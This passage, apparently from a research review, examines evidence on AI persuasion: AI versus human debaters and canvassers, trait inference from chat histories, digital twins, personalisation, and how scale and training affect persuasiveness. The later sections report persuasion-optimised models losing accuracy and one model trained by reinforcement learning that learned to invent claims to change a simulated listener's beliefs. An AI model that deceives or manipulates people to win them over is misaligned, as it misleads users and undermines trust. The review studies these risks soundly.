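E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 61 words by the halfway point, the formula gives a target of 41 words for the rest, which brings the overall average to 51. The formula matches only the average, so the AI could still write longer or shorter replies as needed.

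The tie suggests that the AI was no more persuasive per word than a coached debater. Where it won, it did so by saying more in the same time. That is still a practical advantage, since a campaign has no reason to make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before answering. But many warnings describe a different kind of advantage, in which an AI finds the perfect words for each listener.

### Why the AI won

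The obvious candidate explanation for AI's advantage is the number of factual claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, that a persuader made in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

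Participants' ratings fit this account too. Slowing the AI down cut their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much, and it seemed more human to them.

Still, 13 averages are weak evidence for a theory. Conditions with more claims probably also had more words and quicker replies, and any of these could have produced the same pattern. Averages can also make a relationship look tighter than it is, because they hide differences between individual conversations, such as when a debater makes 30 claims to one person and five to another.

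The experiment with the slowed-down AI avoids some of these problems, because the researchers assigned people to it at random. But it changed length, speed and claim density at once, and people may have lost interest while they waited 92 seconds for each reply. To isolate the effect of claims, an experiment would have to keep length and speed the same and vary only how many factual claims the AI made. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the evidence only as "consistent with" their explanation.

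Outsiders also cannot easily test other explanations, because the team released only 24 example transcripts and the measures it computed from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not allow researchers to share such transcripts. Many contain personal data, and a developer could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

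#### Does the amount of information matter?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied the elements of AI persuasion more directly, though on a different subject. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and say why they found it convincing. An AI then argued against it. In the standard version of the first experiment, average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0–100 scale.

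In another version, the researchers told the AI to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". It used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made 17.7 factual claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Removing the facts weakened the effect much more. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI instead used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. In a second experiment, a single AI message that answered the person's own reasons, without any conversation, produced an estimated 79% of the full effect.

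These results support the idea that facts persuade people, but they seem to be evidence against the idea that more facts persuade people more. If an AI can use half as many words without becoming less persuasive, it is puzzling that slowing it down eliminated its entire lead over the debaters.

A rough calculation makes the two studies look less contradictory. Hackenburg and colleagues' handicap cut the number of claims by two-thirds, from 37 to 12, and cost the AI about 4.1 points. Suppose that the loss came entirely from the missing claims and followed their logarithmic pattern. The smaller cut in the conspiracy experiment, from 26.2 claims to 17.7, should then have cost about 1.4 points:

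4.1 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.4

Costello and colleagues could not reliably have detected a loss of 1.4 points. Their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Their 95% interval for the shorter version runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more persuasive, so it barely includes a loss of 1.4 points. The calculation also assumes that facts about pensions and facts about moon landings are equally persuasive, which nobody has shown.

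When the researchers told the AI to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and dropped much of the friendly small talk and reassurance, so it may also have cut what mattered less. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and the next ten facts may add little. Relevant evidence clearly matters in these conversations, but it is still unsettled whether the amount of evidence matters too.

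Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Their study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't test this, but the fact that coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI gives it some support. People have trouble having the right fact ready. A well-informed friend might be able to explain the flag on the moon but is unlikely to be able to explain the steel in the World Trade Center as well, while an AI can explain both within seconds.

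### Beyond arguments about policy

People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the UK firm AppcoUK, or with an AI about a neutral subject. The cause suited the canvassers because their firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

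People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more. That makes Claude nearly three times as effective (more than three times, according to one version of the paper's abstract), but the ratio is unreliable. The interval for the canvassers runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, so their true effect could be close to zero or not far below Claude's. The 10.8 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

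Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six that Claude had no instructions to use. These ratings are weaker evidence than the donations, because people who have just given money may think better of whoever asked for it.

The experiment shows that AI's advantage isn't limited to survey answers. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much easier decision than giving about £36.50, the average donation from the firm's real donors. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable in a follow-up months later.

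None of the four experiments included salespeople, who make their living persuading strangers to spend much larger sums. The best recent evidence on them is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company and trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned visitors on 20 websites to Javo or to the staff who already answered live chats there. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with a human went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Javo therefore did about as well as the staff, at 1.8% of their cost per conversation.

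Even if the figures are right, the comparison has two problems as a fair contest. Javo introduced itself as an AI, so the people who chose to chat with it may have differed from those who chose to chat with a human, and random assignment does not correct for that. Live-chat staff also may not be good salespeople. Tannenbaum cites a test with simulated customers in which the strongest of 15 models matched junior and intermediate salespeople working in Chinese, but not experts.

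The trial also gives reason to doubt that a general chatbot would have done as well. Across all 100 websites, Javo's success rate was 21.6% higher than an otherwise identical agent's running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the same gap held on the 20 websites with staff, the general model would have lost to the staff. The gap is also good advertising for Javo, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the trial.

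### What the experiments left out

The debaters' messages averaged 51 words and took about 92 seconds, or roughly 33 words a minute, including time to read and think. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute. If the AI won by getting more information across, people should do better against it on the phone or at the door, where they can speak several times faster than they type. An AI that speaks would also have to slow down, because people can't skim speech the way they skim text.

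Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the result might differ in person, where a persuader's warmth and standing may count for more. But they cite earlier research that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text, and found that adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

The rules of the chat also slowed the humans down. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers had good reason for these rules, since people could otherwise have pasted in AI-written text. But someone texting voters for a real campaign can use answers prepared in advance, and a debater with a week's notice could have written dozens of good paragraphs. This may be the contest's most important limitation, because the rules restricted people's speed, and speed seems to have decided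 the result. An experiment that let debaters paste in their own prepared material would show how much of the gap remains.

The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. A voter might listen to one good point from a sister or a union representative but ignore 37 points from a stranger.

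Participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. The experiments therefore did not measure canvassers' skill at getting people to stop and talk.

It is less clear how much it mattered that participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI. When Costello and colleagues told people in advance that an AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, a drop not detectably different from that in the standard version. But Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which a chatbot did as well as proficient staff when it did not disclose that it was a bot, while disclosing this at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. That chatbot was much more primitive than today's, and people may be more willing to accept counterevidence from a machine than to borrow money from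 one.

The results support calling AI superhuman, in the sense of out-persuading the best human persuaders, in typed conversations with strangers about policy questions and very small donations. Even there, "best" means the best people the researchers could recruit. Debaters may be poorly matched to the task, since they train to win over judges by speaking, and few people spend their careers typing policy arguments to strangers. But the tournament winners, whom the researchers selected for success at online persuasion, still lost by 5.6 points. The claim does not yet extend to sales, where the best evidence shows a tie, or to negotiation, which these experiments did not test.

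## Whether AI can model individuals and target them

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a system could learn about someone and work out what would persuade that particular person. The same fear surrounded Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. To target people this way, an AI would have to infer facts about a person from what they write, predict how that person will respond to something new, and use the prediction to persuade them better than a generic message would. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. AI can already infer many basic facts about people, but it predicts individual responses poorly, and having personal information has so far made it only slightly more persuasive.

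### Inferring facts from what people write

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. They then used Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to predict each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

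| Fact | Llama 3.3 | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means the model finds most members of a group and rarely puts other people in it. The first 5% of the history was enough for at least half of the users whose gender or country the model settled on correctly. Age usually required much more of the history.

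Some of this is unsurprising, since a Brazilian's use of Portuguese is a strong clue to their country. Where the clues were weaker, the model relied on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found that it tended to associate technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners and contemporary interests with young people. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

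Such errors may matter more to a persuader than the average score does. A chatbot that mistook a female Nigerian software engineer for an American man would choose its arguments for the wrong person, and her messages might not reveal the mistake.

Assistants in ordinary use have an easier task, because they also have access to the messages that the researchers filtered out. Newer models can probably infer more. But voting preference, which a campaign would most like to know, is among the hardest things to infer. Zaman and Garimella also tested guesses about it for 212 of the Indian users. Guesses from ChatGPT histories scored 0.52, compared with 0.46 for Google searches. Education was much easier to infer, with a score of 0.78.

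AI can guess some personal details better than people can. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred facts about people from the advertisements they had seen online. It was wrong about half the time, but it identified their education correctly 51% of the time and their employment status 53% of the time, compared with 34% and 38% for human judges.

Personality is harder to infer than nationality. Psychologists usually describe it with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot estimated people's traits from a guided conversation. Its estimates had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with their questionnaire results, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Squaring those figures shows that the two measures shared 14% to 34% of their variation. Earlier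 studies of Facebook posts or other text mostly reported correlations between 0.25 and 0.40, so a chatbot's ability to ask follow-up questions may help.

Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, even though the two gave noticeably different scores for extraversion and agreeableness. People's sense that a chatbot has described them well is therefore weak evidence that its profile is accurate.

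### Predicting how someone will respond

Researchers test how well AI can predict individuals by building "digital twins", language models given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as the writer. They compared the results with the models' answers without any posts and with answers drawn from the general population's typical scores.

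The posts did not consistently help, and adding more of them did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, where simply guessing "about average" would also give small errors. They did worse on people with very high or very low scores, such as the unusually anxious people a manipulator might want to find. GPT-4 did better when it received a person's actual trait scores and no posts, particularly on extraversion and neuroticism. It seems able to predict how an anxious person would answer, but has trouble telling from someone's posts that they are anxious.

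All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that built its twins from far more information, using people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods, and compared the answers of the 1,784 who took part with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes.

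They measured accuracy like this:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. This makes poor predictions look respectable, so the baselines matter a lot:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
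| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts such as age, income and party, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved the correlation more, which measures how well a twin predicts who will give higher answers and who will give lower ones. But the correlation was still only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

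Other researchers have reported much more accurate twins. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from the interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey, against 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. The researchers normalised each twin's accuracy by dividing it by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 66%, the twin scores about 0.83. In economic games, the score fell to 0.66.

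The interviews may have been richer than Peng and colleagues' questionnaires, but the two teams also calculated their correlations differently. The interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, so a twin could score well just by predicting what most people would say, such as that they like holidays and dislike queues. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, so the twins could score well only by predicting how people differ from one another, which is what targeting requires.

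Even an excellent twin of this sort might not be much use to a persuader, because predicting what someone thinks about pensions is different from predicting which argument will change their mind. In the first study of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real participants. Those were average effects across the group, and to choose an argument for one person, a model would have to predict how the effects differ from person to person.

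### Whether tailored messages persuade better

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about the recipient, such as their age, politics, personality or earlier statements. In politics, people often call it microtargeting. How much more persuasive it can make a message depends on how well the persuader knows the recipients and how much people differ in what persuades them.

Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about fairness. Half of the voters would move 10 points after the cost argument and 6 after the fairness argument, and for the other half it is the reverse. If everyone gets the same argument, the average shift is 8 points. If the campaign instead guesses which argument suits each voter, and is right with probability p, the average shift is:

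10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

Perfect guesses would produce a shift of 10 points, 2 more than sending everyone the same message. Guesses that are right 60% of the time would gain only 0.4 points, and guesses that are right less than half the time would do worse than the single message. If the cost argument worked best on everyone, even perfect knowledge of each voter would gain nothing.

The largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, involved 76,977 people in the UK and found a gain of about that smaller size. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. In the first, the chatbot received the person's starting attitude and their written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model used all of this information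 to choose the most persuasive of the chatbot's possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

Choosing among possible replies is a simple version of the LessWrong commenter's idea of testing arguments on a simulated person. Hackenburg and colleagues' system had only a short profile to work from, so a better system might have a larger effect. Still, their study tested the mechanism that many people fear and found a small gain.

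*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared personalisation with a good generic message more directly. It reports two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to their background and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a "motivational interview" that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected each to work better than the one before.

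Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored one. The motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so Argyle and colleagues would have missed a gain as small as 0.43, and their result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' on personalisation.

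But the two studies had different results on conversation. Argyle and colleagues found that a conversation was no more persuasive than a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The studies used different models and topics, and Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept their conversations short. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to respond to what someone says, which is itself a kind of tailoring.

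The "non-personalised" chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study still read participants' replies and could respond to them. If a tenant said that rent caps would stop new construction, the chatbot could answer that objection without knowing the tenant's age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a chatbot gains from extra information about someone it is already talking to.

### Why some experiments found gains

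*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of personalisation. In 600 short online debates, 900 participants each debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had those facts, its odds of bringing the participant closer to its side were 81.2% higher than those of a human opponent without them. GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% of the cases where they differed. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

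The data don't establish that the personal facts made the difference, although the original paper concluded that they did. One result can be statistically significant and another not without the two being reliably different from each other, so GPT-4 with the facts must be compared directly with GPT-4 without them. The original version of that comparison contained a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is compatible with no benefit and with a very large one.

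If the benefit is real, the format of the debates could help explain it. The researchers randomly told participants which side to argue, so what participants typed revealed little about their real views. They also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, which left little room for the many facts that seem to drive persuasion in longer conversations. Knowing six facts about the opponent might be more useful in those conditions. However, GPT-4 also had no replies to learn from when it wrote single messages in Argyle and colleagues' study, and tailoring didn't help there. Chance remains a good explanation of the difference between the studies.

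Other positive findings came from experiments without a suitable comparison group. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots argued about politics with voters. Every chatbot used personalisation, which looked like the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, and found no significant difference.

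Yazan and colleagues' own experiment shows that tailoring can backfire. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city's flood barrier, for which experts recommended setting aside a budget to cover risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. For some participants, it said it would explain things based on their background and added analogies from their job or hobbies. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. When it combined tailoring with a warm tone, it did about as well as when it used neither.

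The announcement may have made participants suspicious, and a subtler assistant would not draw attention to what it knew. The analogies also made the answers longer without adding evidence. Across all styles, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, so the assistant did not need to know participants' hobbies to have a large influence on their decisions.

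Personalisation showed some benefit in charity appeals. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 people. Each participant saw six short social media posts and could share a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Others suited someone quite different, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

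Correct tailoring helped in the second experiment but not in the first, where wrong tailoring did worse. The posts were limited to 280 characters, so tone and choice of values may have mattered more than evidence. Participants also saw all six posts on one page, which makes it easier to notice one that suits you than in an ordinary feed. The worse result for wrong tailoring matters because Caffier and colleagues asked people about their traits, whereas a system that had to infer them would often get at least one wrong. If it were right 80% of the time on each of four independent traits, it would get all four right for only 41% of people (0.8⁴).

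A persuader could also try to read people's reactions as they happen. In an early study, *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of 24 people in virtual reality headsets, and found that participants moved more towards its position when it had these signals. But the chatbot also received extra instructions about adapting its tone along with the signals, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

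### What months of conversation might change

The results may be disappointing because researchers have tested the wrong kind of knowledge. A few facts from a survey describe a type of person, but someone who has used an assistant for months may have told it about their marriage, their debts and last week's argument with their brother. Argyle and colleagues accept that some hard-to-obtain information might have a larger effect than the information they used, and that repeated contact might too.

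People reveal a lot about themselves to ChatGPT. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages. It kept appearing throughout people's histories, with only about half of it in the first half of a history. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations. They also found that ChatGPT's memory feature had created over 95% of the entries in the user profiles they examined without the user asking it to.

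Those profiles aren't always accurate. Zaman and Hoque report that the memory feature tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. For example, someone who complained about sleeping badly during exams might be recorded as an insomniac. Such a profile would give an assistant many intimate details about its user, but some would be false.

The closest test of accumulated knowledge about a user lasted only five days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long survey, and a third group's started each day with no information about the person.

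As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful. These changes were just as large in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot had no memory. Memory or a profile also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test at the end. This is some evidence that repeated use can build trust even without personalization.

There were a few signs that memory matters. When the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster, and they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions at the end. Akbulut and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance or correct them for the number of comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance. People with personalised chatbots were less willing to follow advice at the end of the first day. The chatbot with memory had no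 earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its memory can't explain this, but its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

None of this directly tests persuasion, because the chatbots were giving relationship advice and nobody had told them to win people over to a particular position. Five days is also very short compared with years of use, and users of companion apps may confide in a chatbot far more than paid participants do. A 2025 review by Hölbling and colleagues listed both personalisation and effects over time as understudied, and even fewer experiments combine the two.

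A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could recruit people who had used an assistant for at least a year and were willing to share their histories, as more than 1,000 people did for Zaman and Garimella. They would randomly assign each person to a chatbot that had read their history, one that had read a stranger's, or one that had read nothing. All three would argue for the same position. Comparing the first two would show whether any advantage came from knowing the person or just from having more text.

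The number of participants would depend on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Researchers would need fewer people to test a claim that intimate knowledge gives AI a large persuasive advantage than to test a claim of a small one. If changes in attitude had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an advantage of 1 point would take about 6,400 people per group, but detecting one of 10 points would take only 64.

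## Whether larger or specially trained models will persuade much more

Knowing more about the listener has made AI only a little more persuasive so far, but developers could also build larger models or train models specifically to persuade. The best evidence on both comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. It suggests that a tenfold increase in model size adds a point or two to the persuasive effect. Training and instructions can add more, but they also tend to make the AI less accurate.

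### What the "levers" study varied

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. UK adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The study reports 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once; 42,357 different people took part. The models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which can run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

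| What changed | Comparison | Gain (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Size | Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | Open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | Companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations | Open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
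| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" instead of "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Personal information instead of none | 0.4 |

### Larger models

Size here means the computing power that went into a model's initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power:

new effect = current effect + 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ current computing power)

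The most advanced models of spring 2025 moved people by about 10.6 points. Each tenfold increase in computing power is estimated to add 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, a model with 100 times the computing power of those models would gain about 3.2 points and reach 13.8. Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take nearly five million times the computing power.

This extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, that companies refine larger models as they do current ones, and that the people, issues and length of conversation stay the same. The first assumption may overstate the gains from larger models. In the first experiment, Meta's Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) moved people by 5.2, 8.0 and 8.7 points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters used about nine times more computing power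 and added 2.7 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion used about six times more and added only 0.8. The gains may be levelling off, but the intervals for the two larger models overlap, so the difference could also be noise.

The second assumption already fails. When the researchers gave open models identical post-training (the further training that shapes how a model behaves), each tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates put both at several times its size. The amount of computing power a company will use is therefore a weak predictor of how persuasive its next model will be.

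### Training a model to persuade

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues believe was the same size. That gain is larger than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They attribute it to post-training, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

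Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade on purpose, in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and the models that learned from them were not clearly more persuasive. The other was reward modelling, which worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far the person's attitude moved.
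2. They trained a version of GPT-4o, the "reward model", to read part of a conversation and predict that movement.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model learns nothing in this process. All of the gain comes from selection, and a simple formula shows what limits it:

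gain per reply ≈ r × s × m

Here s is how much the possible replies vary in persuasiveness (their standard deviation), r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' actual persuasiveness, and m is how many standard deviations the best reply is above the average one. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, m is about 1.6 for 12 replies, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Writing 100 replies instead of 20 would therefore increase the gain by only about a third. A better reward model or more varied replies would probably help more.

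The variety of a model's replies may also explain why reward modelling added 2.3 points to open models but only 0.6 to companies' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The study's best-known figure, that post-training made AI up to 51% more persuasive, comes from the smallest model given that training. Reward modelling raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 405-billion-parameter version, with about 50 times the computing power, had an effect of 7.6 points without reward modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build a highly persuasive AI this way. That worry is reasonable, but the method relied on a specially trained GPT-4o to choose the small model's replies,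 and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with real people. For companies' own models, the average gain was about 6%.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03.

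This is weak evidence against reward modelling. The experiment had about 167 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The imitation stage also had an easy starting point, because the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text. That result is hard to reconcile with most other research and suggests that something about the texts or the setting made persuasion unusually difficult.

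### Instructions and accuracy

Telling a model how to argue worked about as well as reward modelling did on open models. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions. The basic one, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, had an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, a gain of 27%. Storytelling made no detectable difference, and appealing to the listener's moral values reduced the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens first, had worked for Kalla and Broockman's volunteers but did worst here, at 1.5 points below the basic version. It may still be a good method, since people may find an AI's sympathy less convincing than a volunteer's.

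The fact-heavy instructions also made the models less accurate. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell to 62%, from 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

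Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Reward modelling lowered the share by 2.2 points in open models. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share by 4.9 points but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

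Falsehoods might persuade better than facts, or models might make more mistakes when they try to produce more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues think the second is more likely. Someone asked for 25 facts about pension policy will probably run out of the ones they know well. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works.

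If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, training a model only to persuade does not encourage accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme example. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and rewarded it only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, one small model's score for shifting beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of tests, it went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. A simulated listener may be much easier to fool than a person, but the experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to lie when lying earns a reward.

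Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining everything that worked. They used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instructions and training, and checked how far those participants' views had moved. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who were initially opposed, it was 26.1. In these conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 factual claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

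### Newer models and differences between companies

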